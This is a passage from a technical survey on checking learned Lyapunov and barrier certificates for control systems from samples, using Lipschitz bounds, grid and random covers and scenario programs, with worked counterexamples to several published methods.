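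Lindemann, Robey and colleagues later applied the method to lane keeping in a driving simulator in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021). They acknowledge that satisfying all the conditions may not be possible in practice. They used margins of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01 and reported no density check. One car crashed on a course from which they had collected no training data. The theorem would not have covered that course even if all the conditions had been met.

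### Does slack rule out valid certificates?

Requiring slack rejects some valid certificates and shrinks the region that the remaining ones certify. Consider again x⁺ = x/2 with everything beyond ±1 unsafe, now on the states from −2 to 2. The barrier function B(x) = x² − 1 is valid but barely positive just beyond ±1, so no finite grid can prove that it is positive at every unsafe state. B(x) = x² − 0.9 has slack 0.1 at the unsafe states. Its slope is at most 4, so ε can be 0.025, and 40 cells cover the unsafe states. The certified interval shrinks from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 0.949. Using x² − 0.99 instead certifies |x| ≤ 0.995 but needs 400 cells.

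So for this system the objection is about how many samples are needed, since the certified region can come as close to the full one as the number of samples allows.

When the data contain both safe and unsafe samples, the density rules make h ≥ 0 on the ball of radius ε around each safe sample and h < 0 on the ball of radius ε̄ around each unsafe sample. If a safe ball and an unsafe ball overlap, no function can satisfy both conditions, however small the margins. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the requirement h ≥ γ_safe at expert states closer than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h to an unsafe sample, where L_h is the largest of the local Lipschitz constants. Under the density rules, this distance is always more than ε + ε̄. In their planar test, ε + ε̄ is 0.05.

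There the certified set was a ring between radii of about 0.233 and 0.4. Its area is a little over half that of D, which the paper gives as the ring from 0.133 to 0.467. The states that are actually safe in this problem are all those with both coordinates at most 1, a far larger set, so most of the reduction comes from where the expert went and much less from the margins. For example, the states in the hole in the middle of the ring are safe, but the method labelled some of them unsafe because no demonstration passed through them. The paper proposes leaving out such artificial unsafe samples when a trajectory can leave the hole only through the certified set.

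*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to systems whose state can also jump, such as a bouncing ball. In simulation, the learned function kept the ball within its speed limit and was slightly more conservative than one derived by hand.

Some systems have no barrier function with slack in its dynamics condition. Suppose each step rotates the plane by a fixed angle about the origin. A state in the disc of radius 1 centred there never leaves it, and B(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 proves this, but its dynamics condition holds with equality on the edge of the disc. If any barrier function B had slack δ, every step would carry the set where B ≤ 0 into the smaller set where B ≤ −δ. This is impossible because a rotation preserves area. The same argument applies to a frictionless pendulum with no motor, which preserves area in the plane of angle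 and angular velocity.

Such a system also has no protection against disturbances, because a small outward push at the edge of the disc moves the state outside. If the dynamics condition holds everywhere with slack δ, and B has Lipschitz constant L_B, the certificate tolerates a push of size up to δ/L_B at every step. To get this protection, a designer has to check the samples with slack Lε + δ, because a slack of exactly Lε at the samples guarantees none between them.

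## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a certificate condition

A computer can compute the slack of a condition from samples, but evaluating q at more states never establishes the Lipschitz constant L. A proof has to derive L from what is known about the certificate, the dynamics and the controller.

### Combining the constants of the parts

Write the next state as f(x, u), with the control input u shown separately, and let π be the controller, so that u = π(x). The decrease condition for a Lyapunov function is then

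q(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x).

Let V, f and π have Lipschitz constants L_V, L_f and L_π in the 1-norm, where L_f covers changes in x and u together. Take two states a distance d apart. The controller's outputs differ by at most L_π·d, so the state-input pairs differ by at most (L_π + 1)d. The next states then differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)d, and the values of V there by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)d. The term V(x) adds at most L_V·d, which gives

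L = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V.

Badings and colleagues train with this constant, but their verifier bounds V(x) over each cell by another method and so drops the last term. For the barrier condition B(f(x, π(x))) − λB(x), the last term is λL_B.

Overestimates of the constants multiply, so if each of the three is twice its true value and L_π is well above 1, the first term is almost eight times too large, and a grid in the plane needs up to 64 times as many samples.

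The rule can also be loose even when every constant in it is exact. For the pendulum from the first section with the controller u = −20θ − 5ω, L_π = 20. A small change in θ changes θ⁺ by the same amount and ω⁺ by up to 0.0981 times as much, and changes in ω or u have less effect, so L_f = 1.0981. The rule gives L = (1.0981 × 21 + 1)L_V, or about 24.1L_V. This is loose because the rule multiplies L_π by 1.0981, while the dynamics multiply the torque by only 0.01. With separate constants for the state and the input, the next state changes at a rate of at most 1.0981 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2981, and L falls to about 2.3L_V. Because the state is two-dimensional, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 110.

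The bound on L is also loose for short time steps. As the step shrinks, the decrease in V per step shrinks in proportion, but the bound on L approaches 2L_V instead of zero. Halving the step therefore halves δ/L, so a grid in the plane needs four times as many samples. The true q flattens as the step shrinks, because V(f(x, π(x))) and V(x) nearly cancel. To use this cancellation, a bound needs a Lipschitz constant for the gradient ∇V, which limits how much the slope of V differs between nearby states.

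### Continuous time needs a smooth certificate

In continuous time there is no way to avoid the gradient. If the closed-loop system moves with velocity g(x), the decrease condition is q(x) = ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0. For two states x and y,

q(x) − q(y) = (∇V(x) − ∇V(y))·g(x) + ∇V(y)·(g(x) − g(y)).

If the speed ‖g(x)‖ is at most M, g has Lipschitz constant L_g, and ∇V has Lipschitz constant H (all in the Euclidean norm), then L = M·H + L_V·L_g.

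A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) has no finite H, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, V(x) = x + max(x − 1, 0) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 2 above it. With g(x) = −x, q jumps from −1 to −2 at x = 1. This downward jump is harmless, but an upward jump could make q positive between two samples, however close they are. Smooth activation functions such as tanh or softplus avoid the problem but require computing another bound. A discrete-time condition contains no gradient, so ReLU certificates can be used there.

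### Bounds for neural networks

A feed-forward network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function to each entry. The common activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1 or less, so the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a Lipschitz constant of the whole network. It is quick to compute and usually loose, as a small example from Badings and colleagues shows. Their network has two inputs and two hidden ReLUs:

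y₁ = 4x₁ − x₂, y₂ = −x₁ + x₂, N(x) = max(y₁, 0) + 2 max(y₂, 0).

The 1-norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. The first matrix has norm 4 + 1 = 5 and the second has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 10.

The true constant is 4, the largest absolute value of any entry in the gradients of N. N is linear wherever the on-off pattern of its units stays the same, and its gradient is (4, −1) when only y₁ is positive, (−2, 2) when only y₂ is, (2, 1) when both are, and zero otherwise. All four patterns occur. The product is too large because it doubles the whole 5, although most of the 5 is a change in y₁ and the factor 2 applies only to y₂. It also doesn't account for cancellation where both units are on, since raising x₁ there raises the first term and lowers the second.

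Listing the patterns works for two units, but the networks that Badings and colleagues verify have three hidden layers of 128 units, which allows up to 2³⁸⁴ patterns, more than 10¹¹⁵. Many of these never occur, but no known method finds the exact constant efficiently in general. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, notes that a closely related problem, deciding whether a ReLU classifier gives the same answer throughout a ball around an input, is NP-complete.

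Badings and colleagues tighten the product in two steps. They first weight each hidden unit by how strongly the later layers use it. In the example, y₁ counts half as much as y₂, so the first matrix has norm ½ × 4 + 1 = 3 and the bound falls to 3 × 2 = 6. The best hidden-unit weights give the same bound as replacing every network weight by its absolute value and multiplying the matrices before taking the norm. They then use the identity max(y, 0) = ½y + ½|y|. Half of the network is then linear, so its matrices can be multiplied with their signs kept, which gives (2, 1) with norm 2. The other half keeps the bound of 6. The average, ½(2 + 6) = 4, is the exact constant here.

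LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2019, works in the Euclidean norm. If the input of a ReLU changes by a and its output by b, then b lies between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. Suppose we can find multipliers t₁, t₂ ≥ 0 and a number c such that

(b₁ + 2b₂)² + 2t₁b₁(a₁ − b₁) + 2t₂b₂(a₂ − b₂) ≤ c‖Δx‖²

for every change Δx in the input and all real b₁ and b₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the resulting changes in y₁ and y₂. In the actual network the two added terms are never negative and b₁ + 2b₂ is the change in N, so √c is a Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest c is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. In the example, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 6.8 give c = 17 and a constant of √17.

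| Bound for the example network | 1-norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 10 | 9.62 |
| Weighted layers | 6 | |
| Weighted layers, half linear | 4 | |
| LipSDP | | 4.12 |
| Exact | 4 | 4.12 |

Neither method is exact in general. The matrix in the semidefinite program has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so the program takes a lot of computation to solve for large networks.

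Bound propagation gives Lipschitz constants for parts of the domain. It starts with an interval for each input and calculates an interval for every unit, layer by layer. On the box where x₁ and x₂ are within 0.1 of 1 and 2, y₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and y₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. Both units are on throughout the box, so the gradient is (2, 1) and the local constant is 2, half the global one. If a unit's sign is undecided, the method allows any slope from 0 to 1 for that unit. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds barrier conditions with a sharper form of the method, which carries linear functions through the layers instead of intervals.

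A bound used in certificate checks should be quick to compute as well as tight, because the weights change during training. On their trained controllers and certificates, Badings and colleagues compared their bound with LipBaB, a branch-and-bound solver that can reach the exact constant given enough time. Their method took 0.2 seconds, or 0.0002 seconds once compiled. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to produce its first bound, which was on average 40 per cent larger than theirs, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. One round of their verifier takes about 20 seconds, so they doubt that a tighter constant would be worth the extra time.

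The check can clear a smaller ball than is safe even when L is exact. Suppose a condition fails only where every state variable is negative, and let q(x) = −max(x₁, …, xₙ), which has L = 1. At a state whose entries all equal a > 0, the check clears a ball of radius a, but the nearest violation is a√n away. Leino analyses this geometry for image classifiers. In the cube where every entry is between 0 and ε, no state passes a check for radius ε, but only 79 per cent of the cube is within ε of a violation in two dimensions, and only 8 per cent in six. If q were minus the distance to the violating set, the check would clear the largest safe ball around every safe state. A ReLU network can only approximate that function, because the states at a fixed distance from a corner of the violating set form a curved surface, and a good approximation takes extra units.

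### Constants for the dynamics

The dynamics of a machine may be unknown, unlike the weights of a network. An engineer who has a model can differentiate it, as with the pendulum above, and the resulting constant is as reliable as the model. Without a model, the engineer can assume a constant, for example from the largest acceleration the motors can produce. The proof of the certificate then depends on that assumption.

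It is tempting to estimate the constant from data instead. Mulagaleti and Del Prete have a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every state, so the closed-loop system has no convenient formula. They suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest observed slope,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖,

where f is again the closed-loop system. They correctly call this a lower bound on L_f. Their numerical example then certifies a barrier function with an estimated L_f of 1.4325 and reports no allowance for error. If the true constant were 10 per cent larger, the permitted covering radii would be about 7 per cent too large.

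The slope between two states never exceeds the true constant, so any error in the estimate makes it too low, which is the unsafe direction. The error can be large even in a system with one state variable. Suppose x⁺ = x/2 for all x between −1 and 1, except between 0.499 and 0.501, where x⁺ rises in a straight line to 1.2 at x = 0.5 and then falls back in a straight line. Contact with an obstacle can make a real machine behave this abruptly. States beyond ±1 are unsafe, and the candidate barrier function is B(x) = |x| − 1 with λ = ½.

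Suppose we check the certificate on a grid of 400 cells, each 0.005 wide. The samples nearest the bump are 0.4975 and 0.5025, so every sample lies outside it. The condition function is exactly −0.5 at each sample, and all 79,800 pairs of samples have slope exactly 0.5. The estimate is therefore L_f = 0.5, which gives L = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a required slack of 0.0025. Every sample has 200 times the required slack, so the certificate passes, yet the system goes from 0.5 to 1.2 in a single step. Multiplying the estimate by 100 as a safety factor would raise the required slack only to about 0.13, and the false certificate would still pass. The check fails with the true L_f, which is about 950.

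A bound on the second derivative would fix the estimate. If neighbouring samples on a line are d apart and the slope of f changes at a rate of at most M₂, then the largest slope between neighbours plus M₂·d is a valid constant for the whole interval between the first and last sample. This still requires an assumption about unsampled states, but one that may be easier to justify for a smooth mechanical system. No such M₂ exists for the bump, because it has a kink.

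Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, try to correct the estimate statistically. They draw repeated samples of pairs, record the largest slope in each sample, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. They take L to be the fitted location parameter, which is the distribution's largest possible value. Extreme value theory supports the method when the slopes have a finite maximum and become rarer near it, roughly as a power of the remaining distance. The maxima of large independent batches then approach a reverse Weibull distribution whose upper end is the true maximum.

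The method therefore assumes that each batch is large enough to contain slopes from the regular part near the maximum. In the system with the bump, 82 per cent of batches of 100 random pairs would contain no state inside the bump, and so would have a maximum slope of 0.5. If the bump were a thousand times narrower, practically every batch would miss it. Even when the assumption holds, the fitted value has a sampling error and may fall below L. The paper's confidence level covers the random draw of the samples used to construct the certificate, but not this error.

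One of its own examples shows the risk. The system models the temperatures of three rooms, each between 17 and 30 degrees, with small random disturbances. Salamati and colleagues estimate L = 1.5 and use six million random samples, for which their theorem requires a slack of 0.263L, or about 0.39. The samples give a slack of 0.46, so the test passes. But the published barrier function B has a slope of about 4.7 where all three rooms are at 30 degrees, and the theorem uses one constant for all the conditions, including those on B alone. L must therefore be at least about 4.7, which raises the required slack to 1.23, and the test fails. The certificate may still be valid. B is an explicit polynomial, so its sign conditions can be checked from the formula, and most of the slope cancels in the dynamics condition. That would be a different proof from the published one, and it would need a proven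 constant for the dynamics condition.

### A constant that depends on the answer

With a model, Salamati and colleagues can derive L instead of estimating it. For a quadratic barrier function xᵀPx, they bound L by an expression proportional to ‖P‖, the norm of the coefficient matrix. This is circular, as they note, because L depends on P, but the program that finds P needs L to check whether the samples have enough slack. They avoid the circularity by choosing an upper limit for ‖P‖ in advance, which fixes L, and adding the limit to the program as a constraint. If the program finds no solution, they raise the limit and try again.

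The limit can be very costly. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), a shorter paper by the same group, verifies the temperature of a single room. Salamati and colleagues limit the largest eigenvalue of P to 12, which gives L = 2160 and a requirement of 1,018,779 samples for one state variable. The resulting barrier function is

B(x) = 0.0872x² − 2.1528x + 11.9027.

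The slope of B between 17 and 30 degrees is at most about 3.1. The paper takes the slope of the closed-loop system to be at most 1, so the composition rule gives L ≈ 6.2. This is about 350 times smaller than the paper's value, and roughly 3,000 samples would have been enough. The limit on the eigenvalues of P is a poor measure of steepness because P includes the constant term of B. The largest eigenvalue of the printed solution is 12.0, which is the limit, and almost all of it comes from the constant 11.9027, which does not affect the slope. Limiting the slope of B at 17 and 30 degrees would have been better, because a quadratic function is steepest at an end of the interval and both limits are linear in the coefficients.

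For a neural certificate, one fixes ε and a cap on the network's Lipschitz constant before training. Setting c in the LipSDP inequality to the square of the cap turns the inequality into a constraint on the weights. Training can enforce this constraint with a penalty that grows without limit as the weights approach its boundary. The loss also penalizes any sample with slack below Lε, where L is computed from the cap. Once every sample has enough slack and the weights satisfy the constraint, the covering argument applies and no separate verification is needed. Anand and Zamani used this kind of approach in 2023 to train neural barrier certificates for unknown systems. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) applies it to Lyapunov functions that prove that different trajectories of a system converge towards each other.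 The cap bounds only the network's Lipschitz constant, so a constant for the unknown dynamics still has to be assumed.

Badings and colleagues set the margin in their training loss to the covering radius times L, computed from the current weights. Scaling up the certificate therefore raises the margin too, and they do not cap the certificate. They also penalise large Lipschitz constants when they first train the controller.

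### Why a logarithm helps

A cap that is too low excludes every valid certificate, because a certificate has to rise by some minimum amount from the initial states to the unsafe ones. This minimum is very large in one method for systems with random disturbances, which is used to show that the system reaches a target set before any unsafe state with probability at least p. The certificate is a positive function W with W ≤ 1 at the initial states and W ≥ 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones, and its expected value must fall at every step until the system reaches the target. A positive quantity that starts at or below 1 and does not rise on average has probability at most 1 − p of ever reaching 1/(1 − p).

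For p = 0.999999, W has to reach a million. If the initial and unsafe states are 0.5 apart, the Lipschitz constant of W is at least 999,999/0.5, or about two million.

Badings and colleagues train the logarithm V = ln W instead. It has to be at most 0 at the initial states and at least ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 at the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 28. The decrease condition becomes

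ln E[exp(V(next state))] < V(x),

where E is the average over the disturbance. It says exactly the same about W as the original condition, so the gain comes entirely from the step between samples. Let K = L_V·L_f(L_π + 1) and let τ be the covering radius. Moving from a sample to another state in its cell changes V at the next state by at most τK, whatever the disturbance. This multiplies exp(V) by at most exp(τK), and the factor can be taken out of the average. The allowance is therefore a fixed percentage of W. A check on W itself has to subtract a fixed amount everywhere, and the steepest part of W, near the unsafe states, determines that amount.

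Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9999, K = 20 and τ = 0.001. At a state where V = 5, W is about 148.4. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of W to be below 145.5. The direct check uses the constant K/(1 − p) = 200,000, so it subtracts 200 from W and requires an expected next value below −51.6, which is impossible because W is positive. Raising this threshold to 145.5 would require reducing the covering radius τ to about 0.000015, which makes the cover 68 times finer along each axis.

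The same idea works without randomness. In the one-dimensional worked example with V = x², ln V falls by at least 0.446 at every step. Its slope is at most 2/r outside the excluded interval |x| < r, so the composition gives L = 4/r. For r = 0.02, 440 cells are enough, compared with 24,500 for x².

Badings and colleagues tested their two improvements, the logarithm and the tighter network bounds, separately and together. The table gives average times in seconds, including training the certificate, for a pendulum with random disturbances. A dash means at least three of ten runs had not finished after 30 minutes.

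| Method | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.9999 | p = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm and tighter bounds | 77 | 71 | 107 | 137 |
| Logarithm only | 226 | 229 | 239 | 218 |
| Tighter bounds only | 108 | 191 | – | – |
| Neither | 721 | – | – | – |

The logarithm makes the high probabilities reachable, and the tighter bounds then save time. On a harder arrangement of initial and unsafe states for a linear system, the logarithm alone failed at p = 0.999 and above, while the logarithm and tighter bounds together reached 0.999999 in about three minutes. The combination was less reliable with more state variables. For a planar robot with three state variables, it reached 0.9999 but not 0.999999, and in a preliminary test with four, only five of ten runs succeeded within 90 minutes.

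## Random samples in place of a grid

A grid check needs the next state from each grid point. A simulator can start at exactly those points, but a real machine usually starts only near them, and existing records contain whatever states the machine visited. Suppose instead that x₁, …, x_N are drawn independently from a known distribution on X, and that we know the value of q at each one. The covering proof does not depend on how the points were chosen, but random points can leave part of X uncovered, so the premise that they cover X holds only with some probability.

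### How many draws make a cover

Suppose X is divided into M cells, each so small that any two states in it lie within ε of each other. In the maximum norm, these cells are cubes of side ε. A grid with the same covering radius can use cells twice as wide because its points are at the cell centres, while a random sample may land in a corner. If every cell contains a sample, the samples form an ε-net.

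Let p be the probability that a draw lands in the least likely cell. All N draws miss a given cell with probability at most (1 − p)^N, so they miss at least one of the M cells with probability at most M(1 − p)^N, which is at most M·e^(−pN). Therefore

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(M/β)

draws form an ε-net with confidence at least 1 − β.

The worked example needed ε = 0.004 on two intervals of length 0.8, which a grid covered with 200 samples. For uniform random sampling, we divide the intervals into 400 cells of width 0.004, so p = 1/400, and 7,913 samples are enough for β = 10⁻⁶. For the pendulum with ε = 0.01 in the maximum norm, the count is about 10.1 million random samples, compared with 94,500 for the grid.

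Part of the difference comes from the proof, which uses smaller cells than necessary, but the logarithm is unavoidable. In the worked example, each of the 200 grid cells has to contain a sample, because its centre must have a sample within 0.004 of it. Hitting all 200 cells takes 1,176 uniform draws on average, because the last few empty cells take a long time to fill.

The confidence level is only needed before the samples are drawn. Afterwards, a computer can mark the cell that contains each sample and check whether any cells are empty. If none are, the cover is certain, and the conclusion is as firm as with a grid. This check takes little more computation than the sampling, because a complete cover has at least as many samples as cells. Successive states from one run of a machine are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, so the formula for N does not apply to them, but they give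 the same guarantee if they leave no cell empty.

### The ball around the worst state

A complete cover is more than one needs to check a single certificate. Let x* be the state where q is largest, and suppose every sample has slack Lr. If some sample xᵢ lies within r of x*, then

q(x*) ≤ q(xᵢ) + Lr ≤ 0,

and the condition holds everywhere. So only one ball has to contain a sample.

Let κ(r) be the smallest probability, over all states x in X, that a draw lands in the part of the ball of radius r around x that lies inside X. The probability that all N draws miss the ball around x* is at most (1 − κ(r))^N. In the worked example, the probability of a hit is smallest for balls centred at the ends of the intervals, where half of the ball lies outside X, so κ(0.004) = 0.004/1.6 = 0.0025. With β again one in a million, 5,520 draws are enough, compared with 7,913 for the full cover.

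This short argument requires x* to be fixed before the draw. If an optimiser has chosen the certificate using the samples, x* depends on them, and the worst state tends to lie where there are none. A more general argument goes through the violation probability. Let μ be a number that q does not exceed at any sample, and suppose that a randomly drawn state has q(x) > μ with probability at most ι. Choose r with κ(r) > ι. Then the ball around any state x of X has too much probability to consist only of states with q > μ, so it contains a state y of X with q(y) ≤ μ, and

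q(x) ≤ q(y) + L‖x − y‖ ≤ μ + Lr.

So q can exceed its sampled bound by at most Lr, and the condition holds at every state if μ + Lr ≤ 0. The smallest usable radius is κ⁻¹(ι), the radius at which κ reaches ι.

The conclusion now applies to every state, so it no longer includes a violation probability. It still includes a confidence level, because the bound ι came from random samples and may be wrong for a share β of all possible draws.

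The radius shrinks slowly as ι falls. For uniform sampling of a unit cube in the maximum norm, the ball of radius r with the least probability is centred at a corner and has probability rⁿ, so κ⁻¹(ι) = ι^(1/n). Checking a fixed certificate down to ι = 0.001 with β = 10⁻⁶ takes 13,809 samples. The last column shows what a grid achieves with at most 13,809 samples.

| State variables n | Radius κ⁻¹(0.001) | Radius of a grid with at most 13,809 samples |
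|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In ten dimensions, a radius of 0.50 is no better than the radius from a single sample at the centre of the cube. A violation probability of one in a thousand therefore puts almost no bound on how far a violating state can be from a sample that passed.

### Thin domains

The volume calculation should count only the part of a ball inside X, but Mulagaleti and Del Prete omit this step in the random version of their certifier. They divide the certified level set into bands by barrier function value and draw uniform samples in each band. If all N samples in a band have slack δ, then with confidence 1 − θ the states without that slack fill at most 7 ln(2/θ)/(3(N − 1)) of the band's volume. They compute the radius of a ball with that maximum volume and conclude that every state without the slack lies within this radius,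 or slightly more, of a state in the band that has it.

The conclusion does not follow. A ball too large to fit inside the set of states without slack must contain a state outside that set, but that state may also lie outside the band, where nothing is known about it.

For example, let the domain be a single strip of length 1 and width 0.0001 in the plane. With 1,238 samples and θ = 0.01, their formulas give a share of 0.01 and a radius of 0.000564, so a slack of 0.000564L would be enough. Suppose q equals −0.000564L everywhere except on a stretch of length 0.0012, where it rises with slope L to a peak in the middle. The peak value is (0.0006 − 0.000564)L, which is positive, so the certificate is false. The samples all miss the stretch with probability (1 − 0.0012)^1,238, or about 23 per cent, so the method accepts this false certificate far more often than the claimed limit of 1 per cent.

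Thin bands inside a thick level set do less harm, because the formulas give the same number of samples per unit volume however thin a band is, and adjacent bands have nearly the same density. With θ = 0.01, a ball of the required radius that lies well inside the level set receives about 12.4 samples on average, and the probability that it receives none is about four in a million. The proof is wrong for such a ball, but the certificate is still sound at the stated confidence. The margin comes from the factor 7/3 and the 2 inside the logarithm, neither of which is needed to check one fixed certificate.

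At the outer edge of the level set, this margin is enough as long as at least 37 per cent of the ball lies inside the set. If the edge is flat, half of the ball lies inside. At a sharp corner, or in a level set narrower than the ball, the stated confidence can be false. Replacing the volume of the whole ball with the smallest volume that a ball has inside the set fixes this.

### Fitting the certificate to the samples

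The general argument needs a bound ι that is valid for a certificate fitted to the samples. Scenario programs provide one. They are the minimisation of μ described in the discussion of slack, with random samples in place of a grid. For a certificate with v adjustable coefficients, one solves

minimise μ, subject to q(xᵢ) ≤ μ at every sample xᵢ,

over μ and the coefficients together. The program must be convex, as a linear program is. Let μ* be its optimal value. As Samari and colleagues set out the standard result, with confidence at least 1 − β a newly drawn state has q(x) > μ* with probability at most ι, provided that

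Σ C(N, i) ιⁱ(1 − ι)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to v,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of N samples. The left side is the probability that N draws include at most v states from a set of probability ι.

The formula depends on the number of coefficients, v, because at most v + 1 samples determine the solution of a convex program with v + 1 variables. Deleting any of the others leaves the solution unchanged, so they act as independent tests of it. If the solution violated its bound with probability above ι, these samples would all satisfy the bound with probability at most (1 − ι)^(N−v−1). We don't know in advance which samples determine the solution, so we multiply by the number of possible choices, which gives a cruder version of the formula. With v = 0, only μ is adjustable, and the sum reduces to (1 − ι)^N, the probability that a fixed certificate with violation probability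 ι passes all N checks.

The Lipschitz correction is then the test

μ* + L·κ⁻¹(ι) ≤ 0.

If it succeeds, the fitted certificate satisfies its condition at every state, with confidence 1 − β. The Lipschitz constant L must be valid for whichever certificate the program returns.

Without the correction, a scenario solution can be wrong almost every time. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives a small example that amounts to finding the largest number x with x ≤ d for every d between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but the scenario solution is the smallest sampled d, which is positive with probability 1 for any number of samples. Similarly, the largest level set that contains no sampled unsafe state will usually contain a few unsampled ones.

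Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proved the correction in a general form, extending earlier work by Kanamori and Takeda on the worst violation of a sampled program. They require a lower bound on the probability of every ball, counting only the part of the ball inside the sampled set, so thin sets cause no error. They also tested the result on a problem with a known answer. The problem is to maximize x₁ + x₂ over points (x₁, x₂) in the unit square, subject to x₁ cos d + x₂ sin d ≤ 1 for every angle d. Together these constraints describe the unit disc.

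With 60 random angles and 99 per cent confidence, the scenario formula gives ι = 0.106. A ball of radius r around an angle has probability r/π, so κ⁻¹(ι) is about 0.33, and with L = √2 the correction allows the solution to violate a constraint by up to 0.47. The solution is the corner where two neighbouring constraint lines meet, and at the same confidence it lies at most 0.058 outside the disc. The correction is about eight times too large because a Lipschitz bound allows for a sharp peak in the violation, while the constraint is flat near the angle where it is most violated.

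The next table gives the number of samples each method needs in the worked example, for a radius of 0.004 and β = one in a million, assuming that L = 3.6 is valid for every candidate.

| Use of the samples | Number |
|---|---|
| Grid | 200 |
| Random, one certificate fixed before the draw | 5,520 |
| Random, fitting one coefficient and μ | 6,668 |
| Random, full cover | 7,913 |
| Random, fitting nine coefficients and μ | about 13,100 |

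With three or more coefficients, the scenario formula requires more samples than a full cover does. A full cover is also valid for any certificate, however it was chosen. For a box-shaped domain, scenario programs are therefore attractive mainly when the certificate has very few coefficients, or when the designer can accept a violation probability and doesn't need the Lipschitz step.

Salamati and colleagues combine several conditions in one program and sample the whole state set. They multiply the condition on the initial states by a factor that is 1 on the initial set and 0 elsewhere, and they treat the unsafe states the same way. The resulting function jumps at the edge of each set, so it generally has no Lipschitz constant there, and samples outside the initial set give no information about the condition inside it. Suppose the state set is a unit cube with six state variables and the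 initial set is a cube of side 0.1. The initial set then fills one millionth of the state set, and 13,809 uniform samples miss it entirely with probability 98.6 per cent. Every sampled condition could hold even though no sample had tested the barrier function at an initial state. Sampling each set separately, or computing a separate value of κ for each, would avoid the problem.

### The price of removing the violation probability

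*Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) applies the corrected scenario program to barrier certificates for deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. One of its case studies is a jet engine model with two state variables. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses the same model to compare that method with its own. In that comparison, the method of Nejati and colleagues needed 257,149 pairs of a state and its successor and about 85 minutes of computation to produce a barrier certificate valid at every state with 99 per cent confidence. That confidence assumes a correct L, but Rickard and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from data, and such estimates can be too small.

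If μ had been the only variable, 257,149 samples would give ι = 0.000018, and any further coefficients make ι larger. For uniform samples on a rectangle, a grid of only about 22,000 states has a covering radius no larger than the resulting κ⁻¹(ι) in the Euclidean norm, and the grid needs no confidence level.

Rickard and colleagues instead train a neural barrier function on whole trajectories and accept some probability of violation. Using 1,000 trajectories and about six minutes of computation, they showed with the same 99 per cent confidence that a new trajectory has at most a 1.5 per cent probability of violating the certificate's conditions. They use a Lipschitz argument only to cover the time between recorded states on each trajectory. Time has one dimension, so the computation this step needs does not grow with the number of state variables.

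For a system with four state variables, they calculate that the method of Nejati and colleagues would need at least 10¹⁹ samples. Their own method used 100 trajectories to show, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that at most 21 per cent of initial states break the certificate's conditions. This guarantee is weak, but it can be computed in practice. They add that no certificate can be valid at every state if some initial states are unsafe, but that a bound on the probability of violation is still meaningful in that case.

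### Certificates trained on their own samples

The scenario formula cannot be applied to a neural certificate by using the number of weights as the number of decision variables. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) shows by a counterexample that in a non-convex program there may be no limit on the number of samples that determine the solution. Without such a limit, there may be no samples left to serve as independent tests. Using (1 − ι)^N instead would also be wrong, because it treats the training states as if they were drawn after the certificate was fixed.

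One remedy is to draw fresh samples after training and check the finished network on those, which requires the 5,520 samples of the worked example in addition to the training set. Another is to show that the training samples cover X.

Rickard and colleagues use a third approach. Their training algorithm records a compression set, a subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same network on its own. The remaining trajectories did not affect the result, so they count as tests, after a correction for the number of possible subsets. The bound on the violation probability gets worse as the compression set grows. In the jet engine comparison the bound was small enough to be useful, but nothing guarantees this in advance.

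If a candidate certificate is retrained on the samples where it failed, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest, the next check needs a fresh draw, because reusing the other samples would test the new candidate partly on states that shaped it. Even with fresh samples, every attempt is another chance for a false certificate to pass by luck. Allowing a failure probability of β/2 for the first attempt, β/4 for the second and so on keeps the total below β. With β one in a million, the tenth attempt then needs about 50 per cent more samples than a single attempt would.

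Confidence describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is valid. Salamati and colleagues explain that if one runs the algorithm many times on different data sets, at most a share β of the runs give a wrong result. Suppose a training method produces 1,000 candidates, of which only one is valid, and a check with β = 0.01 tests each on fresh samples. Up to ten false candidates may pass on average, so most of the accepted certificates could be false although the confidence is 99 per cent. With β one in a million, the expected number of false certificates that pass is at most 0.001, and the check needs only three times as many samples.

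## Unknown, noisy and random dynamics

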